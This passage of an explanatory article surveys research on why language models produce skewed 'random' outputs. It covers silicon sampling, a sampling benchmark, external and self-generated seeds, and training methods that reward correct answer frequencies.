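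The same six models wrote descriptions of a person in a coat, for use with an image generator. The prompt gave exact targets for gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour. GPT-4o described men 75% of the time instead of 49.5%, and it never described a Hispanic person, although the target was 20%. Llama 3.3 gave 96% of its people green coats, although seven colours should have been equally common.

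A simple program can solve both problems. It can shuffle the four options after the model writes them, and pick the coat colour at random before putting it in the request.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of people in surveys, a practice known as silicon sampling. They describe a person to the model, ask it to answer a survey question as that person, and count the reply as one response. Repeating this with many descriptions is supposed to produce a realistic spread of opinion.

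Jang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They described each simulated person by race, sex, age, education, income and political party. To measure how much the answers varied, they asked five simulated people 20 questions, 50 times each. All 50 answers were the same in 57 of the 100 combinations of person and question, and more than 90% were the same in 80 of the 100.

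A description with six traits fits many people, who don't all agree, and the method treats each call as a random draw from that group. The answers should therefore vary between calls, even though a real person might give the same answer 50 times. Suppose a population consists of four equal groups, in which 60%, 60%, 55% and 45% of people support some policy. Overall support is 55%, but if a model always gives each group's majority answer, the simulated survey will show 75%.

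In the full test, with 100 simulated people for each of 100 questions, GPT-4o's simulated answers differed from the real results by 0.46, and its direct estimates by 0.22. The direct estimates were still more accurate when the researchers matched the simulated people to the actual respondents. Varying the order of the options and the wording of the questions reduced the error of the simulated answers by 21%, to about 0.36.

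Someone who only wants the overall percentages should therefore ask for them directly. A researcher who needs separate respondents, for example to simulate how people influence each other, could instead ask the model for the probabilities of each person's answers and let ordinary software make the draw, as Wagner and Abend suggest for random choices in general.

### A benchmark of random processes

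*UnpredictaBench* covers a wider range of tasks, with 448 problems based on 40 well-known distributions and a set of real-world processes. In some problems, the model must draw a random sample from a named distribution. In others, it is given a short computer program or a description of a situation, such as an engineer inspecting six components with different chances of failure, and must produce a possible output. Other tasks include shuffling lists and answering questions about unpredictable computer systems.

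For each problem, the researchers collected 100 independent answers and compared them with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_model(x) − F_true(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of results that are no larger than x. A model fails a problem only if a correct sampler would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tries. With 100 answers, that means a gap of more than about 0.22. The test is lenient, since a coin that came up heads 70% of the time would pass as fair.

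| Sampler | Problems passed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary random number generator | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7% |

Nemotron scored highest of the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.8% of the problems when the researchers used only two answers for each, because almost any two plausible answers pass. Its failures appeared only as the number of answers grew.

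The models in the table had their reasoning turned off. Turning it on for four models raised their scores by at most 3.5 percentage points on the text and code problems.

In the problem about the engineer, a model has to work out the distribution before drawing from it, so it could fail by choosing the wrong distribution. The phrase "one possible" number of failures could also be read as a request for any plausible number. Neither explanation accounts for most of the failures on this benchmark, since two thirds of the text problems named the distribution and GPT-5.4 passed only 10.5% of all the text problems.

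### Random numbers from outside

A defender of the misuse argument can reply that programmers already have random number generators, which work very well and take almost no computing power. A patrol that used one would hold the attacker to 75%. On this view, asking a language model for randomness is like asking it to measure a room's temperature without a thermometer.

The model can still make the choice if a program puts a random number, or seed, in the prompt, as in the test with seven colours. When the options have different probabilities, the model divides the range from 0 to 1 into parts whose lengths match those probabilities. For example, one of Gu and colleagues' targets was 20% left, 40% right, 30% up and 10% down.

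| Direction | Part of the range |
|---|---|
| Left | 0 to 0.2 |
| Right | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Up | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Down | 0.9 to 1 |

A seed of 0.64 gives "up". The seed is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, so it falls in the part for "right" 40% of the time.

For a bell curve, the draw is the value with a share u of the curve below it, where u is the seed. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the curve had a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1, and the seed was about 0.025. About 2.5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, so the draw was −23 − 1.96 = −24.96.

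A model can also draw random numbers by running code, but Gu and colleagues found that this can go wrong. Gemini models wrote sensible programs that called Python's random number function, yet separate calls kept returning the same few values, probably because each program ran in a fresh environment that started the generator from the same state. The researchers then told the models to start the generator from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so and drew correctly, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the necessary line. Calls made at almost the same moment could also produce similar results.

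A model that can't run code can still work through a random number generator's arithmetic in writing. When Gu and colleagues supplied the generator's code and a seed, Qwen3-8B got the right digit 97.5% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 21.3%. This method takes far more computation than running the code. It also needs a seed from outside the model, because models that chose their own seeds picked some more often than others. Gu and colleagues think the practical solution is a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls.

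An external generator works best for the patrol, where someone can list the options and their probabilities. Baldelli and colleagues point out that it helps less with a request like "tell me a random city", because the distribution is implicit and nobody has listed the valid answers. A model could write a list of cities for a program to choose from, but the list would probably favour the cities the model already tends to name. This method doesn't work for a random short story, because the possible stories can't be listed.

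Zhao and colleagues give another reason to want models that can draw at random without help. They suggest that a model needing an external generator has learned to describe randomness but not to produce it. This seems less persuasive, since rolling a die to make a fair choice doesn't show that a person is ignorant of probability.

### Seeds that the model makes itself

If no external generator is available, a model can try to make its own seed. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, tell the model to write a random-looking string of characters and then use the whole string to make its choice. An illustration from Sakana AI, the company where they work, flips a coin with the string xK9mQ3p. Computers store each character as a number, and for this string the numbers are 120, 75, 57, 109, 81, 51 and 112. They add up to 605, which is odd, so the result is tails. (Sakana AI's illustration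 gives the total as 735. That is wrong, but it is also odd, so the result is the same.)

Adding up the characters helps because it dilutes the bias in each one. Suppose 70% of the characters a model writes have odd numbers, and that it chooses each character independently. After n characters, the probability of an odd total is

½ × (1 − (1 − 2 × 0.7)ⁿ)

| Characters | Probability of an odd total |
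|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 53.2% |
| 7 | 50.1% |

Seven biased characters therefore produce an almost fair coin flip. Misaki and Akiba prove similar results for more than two options. They also show that a more complicated calculation can work when the characters depend on each other, as long as each remains partly unpredictable. But if a model writes the same string in every call, any calculation on that string will give the same result every time.

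The method worked well on short lists of options. When Misaki and Akiba asked GPT-4o for heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, it always answered tails, which put its total variation distance from the requested split at 0.30. The string method reduced the distance to 0.11, compared with about 0.04 for a perfect sampler over the same 100 draws. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, came close to a real random number generator. It also played rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, and its average score was near zero with the string method, whereas it lost without it.

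Misaki and Akiba acknowledge that the method has limits. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often can't carry out the calculation, and some models take a shortcut by using only the first character, which may always be the same.

The strings are also less random than they look. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked six models for 1,000 strings of 16 characters each. All six overused some characters, and Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available. Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". The string method also made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse at drawing from four of five continuous distributions, though this is a harder task than choosing from a list, which Misaki and Akiba designed the method for.

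In Guo and colleagues' alternative, Dual-Seed Comparison, the model writes two strings, shuffles each one, and compares them one position at a time. It writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher number and 0 otherwise. For example, the characters in m3Kx have the numbers 109, 51, 75 and 120, and those in Q8b2 have 81, 56, 98 and 50. The comparisons give the binary number 1001, which is 9. Dividing by the 16 possible values gives a seed of 0.5625. For the patrol, this falls in the third quarter of the range, so the model would inspect server C.

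The comparison cancels a bias that both strings share. If a model overuses the letter m, it does so in both strings, and neither is more likely to have the higher character. The only remaining bias comes from ties, which count as 0:

P(1) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2

If the characters match 4% of the time, the probability of a 1 is 48%. This assumes that the strings are independent, which is hard to guarantee when the same model writes one after the other.

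The researchers tried a shorter version, without the shuffling, on the exam task. The table shows where Qwen3.5-9B put the correct answer in 1,000 questions.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.3% | 20.3% | 63.9% | 12.5% |
| One string | 14.9% | 32.0% | 37.6% | 15.5% |
| Two strings | 26.2% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 24.1% |

Using two strings made the positions almost even. But the model has to write two strings and work through the comparisons for every question, and an arithmetic mistake can spoil the draw. The method is also unsuitable for a real patrol. Guo and colleagues warn against using it for anything that depends on security, because someone who knows the system well enough might be able to predict the strings.

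### Training on many different answers

Developers can also train the skew away. Baldelli and colleagues compared two training methods, both of which use requests for one random number from a named distribution. Their training improved draws even from unfamiliar kinds of distribution.

With soft targets, the researchers calculate the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the answer should be 10 with probability 50%, 12 with probability 30% and 25 with probability 20%, and each digit is a token. The first token should then be "1" 80% of the time and "2" 20% of the time. After "1", the next token should be "0" with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and "2" with probability 37.5%. Training moves the model's probabilities towards these targets.

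With hard targets, the researchers draw an answer from the distribution and train the model to predict it, as in ordinary fine-tuning. They repeat each request many times, drawing a new answer each time. Because the answers vary, the model lowers its log loss by matching their frequencies. Hard targets took about ten times as many training steps as soft targets and worked about as well.

The effects of training carried over to open requests in ordinary language. Baldelli and colleagues sent each of 102 requests 100 times, asking for things like a name, a city or an animal. On average, 5.8% of Gemma 3 27B's answers to a request were distinct before training, and 40.1% were after training on soft targets. Variety rose significantly in eight of the 12 models but fell in three. The requests don't specify a distribution, so more varied answers aren't necessarily closer to what a user wants.

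On the exam task, most models spread the correct answers more evenly, but soft targets also made seven models produce fewer usable questions. The losses in arithmetic may be due to training on short answers without reasoning. The models predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, so the training didn't simply make all their probabilities more even. Baldelli and colleagues recommend an ordinary random number generator for exact draws from a known distribution, and training when the distribution is only implied.

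### Rewarding the rare answer

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each answer by itself, so it doesn't reward a fair spread of answers. In September 2026, Arabi and colleagues found a way to reward one. They started from a common method in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the whole group gets one score for its spread, every answer's score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

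They instead base each answer's reward on how often the other answers in the group agree with it:

reward = 2 × (target share of the answer − its share among the other answers)

Suppose a model flips a fair coin 11 times and gets nine heads and two tails. Each heads gets a reward of 2 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.6, because eight of the other ten answers are also heads. Each tails gets 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8, because one of the other ten is also tails. Training therefore makes tails more likely, and this effect weakens as the flips become more even.

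Arabi and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, when asked to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Training lowered this to 4.1%, which was still too high. They also tested the trained model on 100 targets from kinds of distribution it hadn't seen in training, and compared it with a version trained directly on the stated probabilities.

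| Version | Median excess TV | General knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Trained on stated probabilities | 0.41 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Trained with the new reward | 0.38 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The new reward improved the draws without the large losses of the other method, though an excess of 0.38 is still far from zero, which a perfect sampler would achieve. Results were better on tasks with at most six options. After training on opinion polls and draws of coloured balls, the model's excess error fell by between 61% and 72% on a task about book preferences that it hadn't seen. This second round of training lowered its general knowledge score by 2.1 percentage points. Larger models might respond differently.

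### Better draws without better confidence

Both training studies show that developers can reduce the skew by rewarding the right frequencies in training. Normal post-training doesn't reward them.

There is no obvious reason why the same training should improve confidence calibration. It teaches a model to match probabilities it is given, but provides no feedback on whether the model's answers to factual questions are correct. A model could learn to simulate fair coin flips and still state 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time.

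Like Baldelli and colleagues, Arabi and colleagues don't report how well confidence matched accuracy. They tested general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, and those scores can stay the same while a model's overconfidence rises or falls. Misaki and Akiba, whose method involves no training, say that their task is different from matching confidence to accuracy.

Training on random draws could still change some measures of confidence as a side effect. In the earlier example of semantic confidence, further training raised the share of replies giving the model's most common answer from 70% to 91%, although that answer was right only 70% of the time. Training that reversed this change would restore the calibration but make single replies less accurate. If the other two answers are right 20% and 10% of the time, the chance that a single reply is correct would fall from about 65%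 to 54%. The confidence the model states in words might not change.
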